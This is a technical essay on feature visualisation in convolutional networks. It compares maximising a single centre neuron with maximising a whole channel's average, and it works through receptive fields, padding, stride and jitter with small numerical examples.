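# Centre-neuron and whole-channel activation maximisation: what each kind of feature visualisation shows and where it misleads

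## How an image is made to excite part of a network

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what a trained vision network has learned. A researcher picks part of the network and constructs an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The researcher then treats the image as a picture of what the part detects, such as a patch of fur or a car wheel. Much of this work concerns convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small detector at every position of the image. The researcher can maximise the detector's response at a single position, usually the middle, or its average response over all positions. The two methods give different pictures of the same detector, and a reader who does not know which was used can easily misread the picture.

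### From a filter to a channel

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, or as three grids if the image is in colour (one each for red, green and blue). A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights learned in training. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation. Fleuret's lecture *Convolutions*, from a deep learning course, gives a one-dimensional example: the filter (3, 2) passing over the signal (1, 2, 3, 4) yields 7, then 12, then 17. The output has three numbers instead of four because the filter fits in only three places.

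The output is large where the patch matches the filter. The chapter *Convolutions for Images* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example with an image 6 pixels high and 8 wide, which has white columns (value 1) at both sides and four black columns (value 0) in the middle. The filter is a single row of two weights, (1, −1), so it subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. Every row of the output is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0. The 1 marks the change from white to black, the −1 marks the change from black to white, and the zeros mark places where nothing changes.

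That output grid is a channel, or feature map. Each position in the grid is a neuron, and the number there is its activation. The neurons in a channel all use the same weights and differ only in which patch of the image can affect them. Each neuron's patch is its receptive field, which is two pixels in this toy case.

Real layers are much bigger. *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of course notes, works through the first layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest. The input is 227 pixels square, and the layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels and three colours deep. Each filter moves 4 pixels at a time. This step is called the stride, and it is the distance in the input between the receptive fields of adjacent neurons. With this stride, each filter fits in (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction, which gives 96 channels of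 3,025 neurons, or 290,400 neurons in total. The layer has only 34,944 learned numbers, because all the neurons in a channel share 363 weights and one bias (a constant that the network adds to the sum).

After a convolution, networks often apply a function called ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative activations with zero. In the edge example, the −1 becomes 0, and only the white-to-black edge still gives a nonzero activation. Feature visualisations are often made using the value before this step, the "pre-ReLU" activation, because when ReLU has set a neuron to zero, small changes to the image usually leave it at zero, and the optimisation has no slope to follow.

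In deeper layers the filters slide over the channels of the layer below instead of over pixels, so receptive fields grow. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width r for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer l has filters of width k_l and stride s_l, then

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 ⋯ s_(l−1).

Two layers of width-2 filters at stride 1 give a receptive field of r = 3. At the last feature map, the receptive field is 195 pixels wide for a version of AlexNet (the 2012 ImageNet winner), 483 for the 50-layer ResNet and 1,311 for Inception v3. In all three, neighbouring neurons in that map sit 32 input pixels apart. In the newer networks surveyed, the receptive field usually covers the whole image, so the centre neuron of a deep channel can in principle respond to any pixel. Pixels near the middle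 of the field influence it more because they have more paths through the network to the neuron. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian, and that the region with substantial influence occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field.

Because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere, shifting the image shifts the feature map with it, a property called translation equivariance. Moving the edge picture two pixels to the right, and filling the gap on the left with white, moves the 1 in each output row from the second place to the fourth. The property is exact for a plain convolution but only approximate in real networks. With a stride of 32, the image has to shift by 32 pixels to move the map by one whole position. Values can also be lost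 at the borders, as the −1 at the end of each output row is when the edge picture shifts.

### The loop

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Activation maximisation uses the same machinery with the roles reversed, so that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Write J for the objective, the number one wants to raise. The procedure is then:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
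2. Run it through the network and read off J.
3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, which gives, for every pixel, how fast J would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly.
4. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, and following the survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, the image I at step t becomes

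I_(t+1) = I_t + ε · ∂J/∂I_t,

where ε is a step size that one picks by trial. The loop ends when the activation passes some threshold or after a fixed number of steps. That number varies a good deal: the default in the software library Lucent is 512, while Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used 1,000.

The loop climbs to a nearby peak in activation, which may not be the highest, and different starting noise could lead to a different peak. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* by running nine random starts per unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. But their images were tiny (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural patches of 12 by 12), and the starts no longer led to similar patterns when they tried natural patches of 20 by 20.

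On its own, the loop also tends to produce high-frequency noise that excites the network but means nothing to a person. Practitioners therefore add a regulariser, meaning any penalty, transformation or constraint that steers the image away from noise. A common one is jitter, which shifts the image randomly by a few pixels before each step.

People also search collections of photographs for the ones that excite a unit most, but a photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. An optimised image should contain only what raises the activation. However, it may look like nothing in the training data, so the unit's response to it may be a poor guide to its response to real images.

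### Two objectives for one filter

Write a[x, y, z] for the activation at column x and row y of channel z, in a layer whose channels are W neurons wide and H high. The neuron objective is the activation at one position:

J_neuron = a[x₀, y₀, z], with (x₀, y₀) by default the centre.

The channel objective is the mean over all positions:

J_channel = (1 / HW) · Σ_x Σ_y a[x, y, z].

The edge detector shows how far apart these can be on one and the same image. Take the activations after ReLU, so that each row reads 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The centre neuron outputs 0, even though the image contains exactly the edge that the filter detects. The channel mean is 1/7. Now shift the picture two pixels to the right. The centre neuron jumps to 1, which is as high as it can go with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the channel mean is still 1/7. (Before ReLU the original picture has a channel mean of zero,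 because the two opposite edges cancel. Whether one reads the layer before or after ReLU can therefore matter as well.)

Two other objectives are common in the same literature. The layer objective, better known as DeepDream, raises the squared activations of every neuron in a layer, which amplifies whatever the layer already detects in the image. The class objective raises the network's score for one output category, such as "banana". That score is a single number with no grid of positions, so there is no choice to make between the centre neuron and the channel average.

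The choice between a single neuron and its whole channel also did not arise when Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009. They applied it to deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, older kinds of network in which a unit has no copies of itself at other positions, and left convolutional networks to future work. In June 2015, in the Google research post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka turned noise into recognisable bananas by requiring the image to have statistics like those of natural images. They also altered photographs and paintings to amplify what a whole layer detected in them, and released the code as *DeepDream* two weeks later. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article on the network GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, presents the neuron and channel objectives side by side, along with the layer and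 class objectives. It uses the channel objective for most of its images, each of which took 2,560 steps.

### Defaults, and a slippery word

Google released the library Lucid in March 2018 alongside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article announced by Olah and Satyanarayan (2018). Lucent offers the same tools for PyTorch. It defaults to the channel objective, so a request for "inception4a:476" excites the whole of channel 476 in that layer. To excite a single neuron, the user has to request the neuron objective by name, and if the request gives no coordinates, Lucent uses the neuron at the centre.

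A grid with an even number of rows and columns has no centre neuron, so Lucent takes the bottom right of the middle four. On a 4 by 4 grid, this is the neuron in the third row and third column. Its receptive field is centred about half a stride below and to the right of the middle of the grid. In a layer with an effective stride of 32 pixels, the offset is about 16 pixels, which is visible in the finished picture and may be the only reason a feature appears off-centre.

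The word "neuron" causes worse confusion, because it is often used for a whole channel. Lucid's introductory tutorial has a line of code under the comment "Visualizing a neuron is easy!", and that line optimises a whole channel. Another Lucid notebook stores a layer name and a channel number in a variable called neuron1. Lucent's guide adds two channel objectives together to show the interaction of "two neurons". Nguyen and colleagues warn in a footnote that they use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, and Zhu and Cangelosi define a unit as a "neuron or channel". This usage is understandable, since the neurons of a channel share one filter and people usually care about the filter. But readers can't tell from a caption such as "neuron 476" which objective produced the image, so they have to check the code or the methods section. Below, "neuron" always means one position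 in one channel.

### What the two pictures should look like

Lucent's *Native Objectives*, the documentation page for these functions, uses translation equivariance to predict how the two images will differ. The same feature excites the same channel wherever it appears, so averaging over the map should fill the image with copies of that feature, while the neuron objective should produce a single instance. The page has no pictures to support this prediction, only a note to add some.

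There is some reason to doubt that exciting one neuron always produces only one copy of a feature, although the prediction is sensible. Nguyen and colleagues describe images made to excite the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. That output is one unit, with no map to average over, yet the images may show several pieces of pepper scattered about the frame instead of one whole pepper. An output unit takes in the entire image, and so, at least in theory, do the neurons in the last layers of many modern networks. Exciting one neuron restricts the image to one copy of a feature only if extra copies elsewhere in the neuron's receptive field do not raise its activation.

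## What each objective rewards, worked out from the convolution

The gradient sets which pixels change and in which direction, so it determines whether the image ends up with one copy of a feature or many. For a single convolutional layer, we can write down the gradient of each objective exactly and find the best image by hand. The result is more complicated for deep networks.

### The two gradients

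Take a one-dimensional image with pixels x_i and a filter with weights w_m, where m counts from the middle of the filter. The neuron centred on pixel j outputs

a_j = Σ_m w_m · x_(j+m).

Raising pixel i slightly changes a_j in proportion to the weight that lies over that pixel:

∂a_j/∂x_i = w_(i−j).

This term is zero if pixel i lies beyond the filter's reach. With j at the centre, it is the entire gradient of the neuron objective. Pixels outside the receptive field therefore have zero gradient at every step, so plain gradient ascent leaves their starting noise unchanged.

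The channel objective averages N neurons, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∂J_channel/∂x_i = (1/N) · Σ_j w_(i−j).

Every neuron contributes the same filter weights, shifted to its own position, so a pixel that lies under three neurons receives three different weights. If brightening the pixel raises one neuron's activation but lowers its neighbours', these contributions partly or fully cancel. If the objective averages activations after ReLU, each neuron contributes only while it is active.

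Both rules carry over to deep networks. The centre neuron's gradient is still zero outside its receptive field, and the channel's gradient is still the average of the gradients at all positions. But each position's gradient now depends on which ReLUs in the lower layers are active for the current image, so it is no longer a fixed set of weights.

### Nine pixels

Let the image have nine pixels, each between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and let the filter be (−1, 2, −1), which responds to a bright pixel between two dark ones. Without padding, the filter fits in seven places, centred on pixels 2 to 8. The centre neuron is centred on pixel 5.

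The gradient of the centre-neuron objective is −1, 2, −1 on pixels 4, 5 and 6, and zero on the other six. Gradient ascent drives those three pixels to (−1, 1, −1), where the activation is 4, the highest this filter can give.

If we now maximise the channel mean after ReLU, starting from that finished image with the other six pixels at grey (0), the seven outputs before ReLU are initially 0, 1, −3, 4, −3, 1, 0. The neurons over pixels 3 and 7 are already slightly active because each shares a dark pixel with the first copy. Ascent therefore brightens pixels 3 and 7 and darkens pixels 2 and 8 until the image holds three copies, with neighbouring copies sharing a dark pixel. The mean rises from 6/7 to 12/7 and then stops rising.

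A better image alternates black and white pixels, with black at both ends. Four of its outputs reach 4, so the mean is 16/7, the highest possible. The mean after ReLU is a convex function of the pixels, so some image of pure black and white attains the maximum. In such an image, each unbroken run of white pixels adds 4 to the sum, whatever its length, or less if it touches the border. At most four runs fit without touching the border. Gradient ascent from the centre image can't reach the alternating image, because the neurons over pixels 2 and 8 are at −3, where ReLU has zero gradient.

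In the alternating image, which is the best one for the channel, pixel 5 is black, so the centre neuron is at −4 before ReLU, its lowest possible value. This depends on the image's size. With eleven pixels, the best image has five white pixels, one of them in the middle, and the centre neuron is at 4. More generally, tight packing can silence neurons at individual positions, and the channel objective does not prevent the centre neuron from being one of them.

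| Image (− black, 0 grey, + white) | Centre neuron before ReLU | Channel mean after ReLU | Channel mean before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 − + − 0 0 0 | 4 | 6/7 | 0 |
| 0 − + − + − + − 0 | 4 | 12/7 | −2/7 |
| − + − + − + − + − | −4 | 16/7 | 4/7 |
| − + + + + + + + − | 0 | 4/7 | 4/7 |

The best image also depends on how the layer treats the border. Suppose the layer pads the image with one zero at each end, so that the filter also fits over pixels 1 and 9. The best image now has white at the odd pixels, where the outputs are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 3, and the mean over all nine positions is 18/9 = 2. The padding inverts every pixel of the best image and changes the centre neuron's output from −4 to 4.

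If we average before ReLU instead, the weights on each interior pixel sum to −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, so its gradient is zero. The sum of all seven outputs reduces to −x_1 + x_2 + x_8 − x_9. The maximum mean is 4/7, and pixels 3 to 7 can take any values. The last row of the table reaches this maximum with a featureless white interior.

This toy example proves that the two objectives can conflict, but not how often they do. The cancellation is complete because the filter's weights add up to zero; a filter with a positive total would also respond to overall brightness. Real features span many pixels and tolerate some variation, so their copies may be easier or harder to overlap than these bars.

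### What averaging removes

The same cancellation occurs with the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. Reinbold and Westermann (2020) point out in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* that averaging its outputs cancels everything except at the border, so the filter degenerates into a detector of colour patches with some border pattern. More generally, averaging over positions eliminates the effect of a linear operation that comes just before it.

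This bears on common practice, because Lucid's tutorial applies the channel objective to the layer before ReLU. Write h_c for the maps of the layer below and S_c for the total of the filter's weights on map c. With stride 1, and apart from the borders, the pre-ReLU channel mean is

J_channel = b + Σ_c S_c · mean(h_c),

where b is the bias. Only the totals S_c appear. A filter that responds to an eye to the left of a nose has the same totals as its mirror image, which responds to an eye to the right, so the pre-ReLU channel mean cannot tell them apart except at the borders. The neuron objective can, because it uses each weight at its own place.

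Pre-ReLU channel images still show features in practice, because the layer below has usually passed through its own ReLUs, which preserve the patterns that earlier filters detect. Averaging before ReLU loses only the spatial arrangement in the last filter, so a filter one position wide loses nothing. For seeing how a channel arranges its parts, it is better to average after ReLU or look at one neuron.

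Averaging after ReLU can make gradient ascent stop below the maximum, as the nine-pixel ascent did at 12/7. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, give a simpler example. The sum of ReLU(x) over all pixels is highest for an all-white image, but ascent never finds that image from random noise, because every pixel that starts below zero has no gradient and never changes. They also built a small convolution with many local maxima, where different starting images lead to very different patterns.

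Their remedy keeps ReLU in the forward calculation but gives negative activations a nonzero slope when computing the gradient. Tested on the class outputs of ResNet18, it raised the average activation after 500 steps from about 300 to 330 without regularisation, and from about 100 to 130 with slight blurring and rotation. So ordinary ascent had stopped before reaching images that excite the same outputs more. The test didn't cover channels, but the channel objective adds up many ReLUs in the same way, so I expect the exact spacing of copies in a channel image to depend partly on the starting noise.

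### How many copies fit

How much room there is for repetition follows from the receptive-field formula given earlier. ResNet34 begins with a filter 7 pixels wide at stride 2, followed by max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each window) over 3 positions at stride 2. That gives

r = 1 + (7 − 1) + (3 − 1) · 2 = 11 pixels.

Adjacent neurons are now 4 pixels apart, so each further 3-wide convolution at stride 1 widens the receptive field by 2 · 4 = 8 pixels. It is 27 pixels wide at the third convolution and 59 at the seventh. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (Kobayashi and Shouno, 2020) reports the same sizes for this network.

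The table shows how many receptive fields fit across the width of the 224-pixel-square input without overlap. It also shows (r/4)², which is roughly the number of neurons in one channel whose receptive fields contain a given interior pixel.

| Layer of ResNet34 | Receptive field, pixels | Separate fields across the image | Neurons sharing a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First max-pooling | 11 | 20 | about 8 |
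| Third convolution | 27 | 8 | about 46 |
| Seventh convolution | 59 | 3 | about 218 |

At the first pooling layer, the centre-neuron objective can change only an 11 × 11 pixel square, about 0.25% of the image. The channel objective acts on the whole image, which has room for 20 × 20 = 400 separate copies of a pattern that size, and more if the copies share pixels, as they did in the toy example. We should therefore expect tiling in channel images of early layers.

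Deeper in the network, each copy takes up more space and each pixel lies in the receptive fields of many more neurons, so a change to the pixel that raises one neuron's activation may lower another's. Once the centre neuron's receptive field covers the image, as the 483-pixel field of ResNet-50's last map does, its gradient can be nonzero at every pixel. The neuron objective is then no longer confined to one part of the image, and it differs from the channel objective mainly in how it weights the pixels.

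The scattered pieces of bell pepper described earlier are an example of this. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) attributes such repetition to the gradient, using an output for "ostrich" to explain why. A step that raises the activation may strengthen the ostriches already in the image or add pieces of new ones. The gradient combines both kinds of change, and they can't be separated.

### The part of the field that matters

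Luo and colleagues measured the Gaussian fall-off in influence by setting a gradient of 1 at the centre of the output map and 0 everywhere else, then passing it back to the input. Optimising the neuron objective uses the same calculation at each step, so their maps show where that objective's gradient is strong.

The Gaussian shape comes from counting paths. With four layers of width-2 filters whose weights all equal 1, the receptive field is five pixels wide, and the number of paths from those pixels to the neuron is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With more layers these counts approach a bell curve. For n layers of width k at stride 1, its standard deviation is

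σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12).

Twenty convolutional layers with kernels of width 3 have a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the effective field has a standard deviation of only about 3.7 pixels, so two standard deviations on either side of the centre cover about 15 pixels. The theoretical field grows in proportion to depth, while the effective field grows only with the square root of depth.

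This calculation assumes equal weights and no ReLU, though Luo and colleagues found nearly the same shape for random weights with ReLU. Training widens the effective field. In a network for labelling street scenes, with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, training increased the effective field's diameter from about 100 pixels to almost 150.

A centre-neuron image from a deep layer may therefore concentrate its detail in the middle, even where the formula gives a receptive field larger than the image. How much it does so also depends on the optimiser. Kobayashi and Shouno used Adam, which divides each pixel's step by the recent size of that pixel's gradient. A pixel far from the centre with a weak but steady gradient can then change almost as fast as one in the middle, but a pixel with zero gradient does not change. So with an optimiser like Adam, the theoretical boundary may shape the image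 more than the bell curve does.

### Why the centre may not stand for other positions

Using one neuron to represent its channel assumes that the other neurons would give the same picture, only shifted. Stride and padding weaken this assumption.

A stride of two applies the filter to the earlier nine pixels only at every second place, over pixels 2, 4, 6 and 8. The alternating image with white at those pixels gives four outputs of 4. Shifting the pattern by one pixel changes all four outputs to −4, so the mean after ReLU falls from 4 to 0. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, describe the same effect for a part detector that fires only when the part is exactly centred. At a stride of two, it responds to parts on even pixels and misses those on odd ones.

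Pooling has the same weakness. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) takes the signal 0, 1, 2, 3, … and keeps the larger number of each pair. This gives 1, 3, … for the original signal and 2, 4, … after a shift of one place, and no shift of the first output produces the second. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) states that a strided layer is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of its stride. With an effective stride of 32 in each direction, equivariance holds for only one shift in 32² = 1,024.

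The effect can be large in trained networks. Azulay and Weiss shifted images by a single pixel and counted how often the network's top answer changed. For three networks from the PyTorch library, it changed between 6% and 7% of the time when they shifted the crop of a photograph, and between 18% and 20% of the time when they shifted a small photograph on a black background. For one version of ResNet50 from another library, it changed 29% of the time in the black-background test.

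They also prove a result that favours the channel objective. Without subsampling, shifting the image leaves the sum over a feature map unchanged, ignoring the borders. With subsampling, individual neurons change, but the sum is still unchanged if the responses vary smoothly enough between positions. When they moved one image vertically, the sum over the map in the last layer of VGG16 stayed roughly the same, even though the map did not simply shift. In two newer networks, the final maps responded to the object at some positions and not at all at others, so the mean is unreliable there too.

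Padding makes a neuron's response depend on its distance from the border. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) fed an image of zeros to a traffic-light detector. The first layer's average map was flat, as expected. The second layer's map had a one-pixel rim of different values, which thickened in deeper layers until lines spread into the interior. The effect was strong enough to make the detector miss a clearly visible traffic light, which scored 7% inside one affected band but scored high again when the scene was moved up or down.

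Networks that classify photographs have a related problem. At the usual input size of 224 pixels, the strided layers of ResNets use the padding only at the top and left, so some layers learn lopsided filters. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained the networks at 225 pixels, where the padding is even, and most of the asymmetry disappeared. Accuracy also rose slightly (from 69.93% to 70.27% for ResNet-18). An off-centre pattern in a visualisation of a standard ResNet may therefore reflect the uneven padding rather than the feature itself.

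Some units appear to depend on the border itself. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that between 1% and 3% of models' complexity goes to detecting the padded edge. The centre is the wrong place to look for these channels, though it is probably the best single choice for most others because it is farthest from every border. In a deep layer, even the centre neuron's receptive field includes padding. ResNet-50's 483-pixel field extends about 130 pixels beyond a 224-pixel image on each side.

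The channel objective has its own bias towards the middle of the image. Alsallakh and colleagues counted the paths from each pixel to the sum of the last convolutional layer, with all weights set to 1. In the nine-pixel example without padding, the counts are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, so the end pixels affect only one neuron each. Zero padding raises the counts at the two ends to 2. In VGG-19, the counts fall moderately around the periphery with the usual zero padding, and removing the padding lowers them over large areas of the image.

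Stride adds a finer pattern. When a 3-wide filter moves two pixels at a time, some pixels feed into two neurons and their neighbours into only one. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the high-frequency noise in optimised images to such checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) describes two of the proposed repairs, blurring the map before subsampling and choosing the sampling grid with the most energy. Visualisations of a network trained without such repairs will include the faults.

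### Other ways to summarise a channel

The mean is one of several ways to reduce a map to a single number, and the nine-pixel example separates them well.

Taking the maximum over positions gives an objective of 4 as soon as the pattern (−1, 1, −1) appears anywhere. Only the most active neuron has a gradient, so the result is one copy of the pattern, as with the neuron objective, but placed wherever the starting noise happened to favour it. This avoids the problem of a faulty or unrepresentative centre neuron, but two runs may show neurons at different positions.

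Squaring the activations before adding them, as DeepDream does for a whole layer, gives strong responses extra weight, because each neuron's gradient is multiplied by twice its activation. Before ReLU, squaring also removes the sign, so the objective rewards the feature and its opposite equally. The alternating image scores 7 × 16 = 112 because outputs of −4 count as much as outputs of 4. After ReLU there are no negative outputs, so this problem disappears, but squaring still differs usefully from taking the mean. A white bar two pixels wide between dark pixels produces two outputs of 2, while a bar one pixel wide produces a single output of 4. Both add 4 to a plain sum, but the squares add up to 8 for the wide bar and 16 for the narrow one, so squaring favours exact copies of the feature over approximate ones.

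Reinbold and Westermann propose a compromise that takes the maximum in each small neighbourhood and then averages these maxima. They wanted to compare features across layers and networks, and objected to maximising a single neuron because the resulting picture depends on the size of its receptive field. They add that a plain mean may be enough if a ReLU or max-pooling comes before it. With neighbourhoods of three neurons, two copies of the pattern, over pixels 3 to 5 and 6 to 8, already achieve the highest possible score of 4. The copies need not share pixels, so this objective still fills the image with copies but no longer rewards packing them tightly.

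The same choice arises when people search a collection for the photographs that most excite a channel. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), the sum tends to select photographs that show the feature in many places, while the maximum selects ones with a strong local instance that can be hard to spot. The sum can also miss a photograph that contains both the feature and its opposite, unless ReLU is applied first. The paper cites earlier work that found the sum better for low-level features and the maximum better for high-level ones. This fits the arithmetic above, since a texture can recur all over a photograph but a whole object usually can't.

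### Dividing by the number of positions

The mean and the sum differ only by the factor N, which on its own does not change which image is best. It need not change the optimisation steps either, because dividing the gradient by its standard deviation cancels any overall scale. The TensorFlow tutorial for DeepDream, the method of Mordvintsev and colleagues, normalises the gradient this way, and takes the mean so that large layers do not outweigh small ones when it combines several.

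The factor of seven matters once a penalty is added, because the penalty does not shrink with the objective. Suppose we subtract λ · Σ x_i² from the objective, with λ = 0.5, to discourage extreme pixel values. In the nine-pixel example, the centre neuron's best image still has its three pixels at full contrast, but the other six are now grey. The best image for the sum after ReLU still alternates at full contrast. For the mean, the gradient of the activations is seven times weaker while the penalty is as strong as before, so the best image still alternates but its white pixels reach only 2/7, or about 0.29.

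ResNet34's channels have many more than seven positions, from 3,136 (56 × 56) after the first pooling layer to 49 in the last map, so a penalty weight that suits one layer can be far too strong or too weak for another. Using the same weight for a neuron image and a channel image also changes the penalty's effective strength along with the objective. Kobayashi and Shouno used one weight for both, but it was so small (10⁻⁶) that the mismatch probably had little effect. With a heavier penalty, a channel image may look paler than a neuron image only because of the division by N. Multiplying the channel objective by N and running it again would test this.

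## What jitter does to each objective

Jitter shifts the picture randomly before each step, so its position in the network's input keeps changing, whereas a penalty lowers the score of pictures with unwanted properties. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, credit the idea of jitter to Mordvintsev and colleagues' work on *Inceptionism*. The shifts have little effect on a channel average, but they can change which image scores best for a single neuron, sometimes so much that the finished picture no longer excites the neuron.

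### Patterns locked to the grid

Stride lets some pixels feed into more neurons than their neighbours do. For a filter (1, 1, 1) that moves two pixels at a time, the gradient of the summed outputs across the middle of the image is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. Every second pixel therefore brightens twice as fast as its neighbours, even though the filter weights its three pixels equally. Over hundreds of steps at the same position, this produces stripes in the image.

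*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that the ratio between the most and least favoured pixels rises from two in one dimension to four in two dimensions. Several strided layers in a row often produce these uneven patterns at several scales. Averaging over a channel doesn't remove the patterns, because the receptive fields of its neurons all start at multiples of the same stride and so the patterns line up.

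A shift of one pixel swaps the favoured pixels with their neighbours. If ascent uses both alignments equally often, every pixel in the middle receives 1.5 on average and the stripe disappears. Shifts of −1, 0 and 1 only make the stripe fainter, with averages of 4/3 and 5/3, because two of the three shifts are odd. To cancel a pattern completely, the shifts must cover every alignment with the grid equally often. Jitter of up to 16 pixels in either direction gives 33 possible shifts, which cover the alignments of a 32-pixel grid, the coarsest in many classifiers, almost equally often.

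Odena and colleagues compared DeepDream images made at a fixed position with images made at a different position on each step. Artifacts were severe in the fixed-position images and milder when the position changed. Some of the remaining artifacts formed a less organised high-frequency pattern, which they attribute to max-pooling.

### The standard recipe

Jitter rarely comes alone. For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* applied this sequence at every step:

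1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edge.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

*SALVE* (2025) still uses this recipe of padding, jitter, scaling, rotation and a central crop to visualise features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activity into more specific parts.

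The two shifts add up. In Lucent, a jitter of d moves the image by up to d pixels in either direction, so under that convention the total shift can reach 24 pixels each way. If both shifts are drawn uniformly, the total shift has a standard deviation of about 11 pixels.

Scaling and rotation displace the centre neuron's feature less than jitter does, because they are normally centred on the middle of the frame. If a detail is 100 pixels from the middle, a 5% enlargement moves it 5 pixels and a 5-degree rotation moves it about 9, but neither moves a detail in the middle. Jitter is therefore the one random transformation in the recipe that moves a feature off the centre neuron.

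### A fixed neuron under jitter

Each step draws one shift at random, so over many steps ascent follows the gradient of an average:

J_jitter(I) = (1/n) · Σ_s J(I shifted by s),

where s runs over the n possible shifts. For the centre neuron, this is its average response as the picture slides beneath it. Without stride, it is the same as the average activation of the neurons around the centre on a picture that stays still. Jitter thus turns the neuron objective into a channel objective over a small window.

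Take the nine-pixel image again, with the filter (−1, 2, −1), whose best unshifted image for the centre neuron is a white pixel between two black ones. Let the shifts be −1, 0 and 1. The centre neuron now reads the patches centred on pixels 4, 5 and 6 in turn. Before ReLU we can add the three copies of the filter and divide by three, which gives an effective filter on pixels 3 to 7 of

(−1, 1, 0, 1, −1)/3.

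The middle weight is zero because the 2 from one copy cancels the −1 from each of the others. The best image has white at pixels 4 and 6 and black at pixels 3 and 7, and pixel 5 can take any value. Its average score is 4/3. But even if ascent under jitter finds this image, the image does not excite the centre neuron when there is no shift, because the neuron's output is then 2x_5 − 2, which is zero if pixel 5 is white and negative otherwise.

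After ReLU, the best image instead has two copies of the feature, centred on pixels 4 and 6 and sharing a black pixel at 5. It scores 4 at each outer shift and 0 at the middle shift, averaging 8/3. A single centred copy scores 4 at the middle shift and 0 at the outer shifts, averaging 4/3.

| Pixels 3 to 7 (others grey) | Centre neuron, no shift, before ReLU | Average over shifts, before ReLU | Average over shifts, after ReLU |
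|---|---|---|---|
| 0 − + − 0 | 4 | −2/3 | 4/3 |
| − + 0 + − | −2 | 4/3 | 2 |
| − + + + − | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| − + − + − | −4 | 4/3 | 8/3 |

The single centred copy is still a local peak after ReLU. At the outer shifts the neuron is at −3, where ReLU has no slope, so no gradient moves the image towards the two-copy solution. The starting noise determines which picture results, so two runs with the same settings can leave the centre neuron at 4 or −4.

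The size of the damage depends on how fine the feature is. For stripes that repeat every p pixels, averaging over n neighbouring shifts multiplies a linear neuron's response by

sin(πn/p) / (n · sin(π/p)).

Averaging over three shifts multiplies the gradient for stripes with a period of three pixels by zero. For stripes with a period of two, the factor is −1/3, and the negative sign makes ascent draw the bars in the wrong places for the centre neuron. With the 33 shifts of 16-pixel jitter, any stripe pattern with a period shorter than 33 pixels keeps less than 22% of its original gradient. These figures are a worst case, because a deep neuron isn't linear and the ReLUs and pooling beneath it make it less sensitive to small shifts. Still, jitter should affect a neuron that responds to a thin line at an exact place more than one that responds to a patch of fur.

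A smooth filter such as (1, 1, 1) is the opposite extreme. Averaging it over the same three shifts gives (1, 2, 3, 2, 1)/3, whose best image is white at all five pixels. The centre neuron then outputs 3 at every shift, which is also its maximum without jitter. The only change is that the image shows a white patch five pixels wide, although the neuron takes input from only three. Jitter can therefore make a feature look larger than the receptive field even when it doesn't lower the activation.

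### A channel average under jitter

The same shifts affect the channel mean much less. In this example, grey fills the gap whenever the nine-pixel image moves. Across the three shifts, each of the seven neurons covers three patches, making 21 in total. Patches centred on pixels 3 to 7 are each covered three times, so they keep their original weight of 1/7. Those centred on pixels 2 and 8 drop to 2/21 each. Patches centred on pixels 1 and 9, which include some of the grey filling, now have a weight of 1/21 each.

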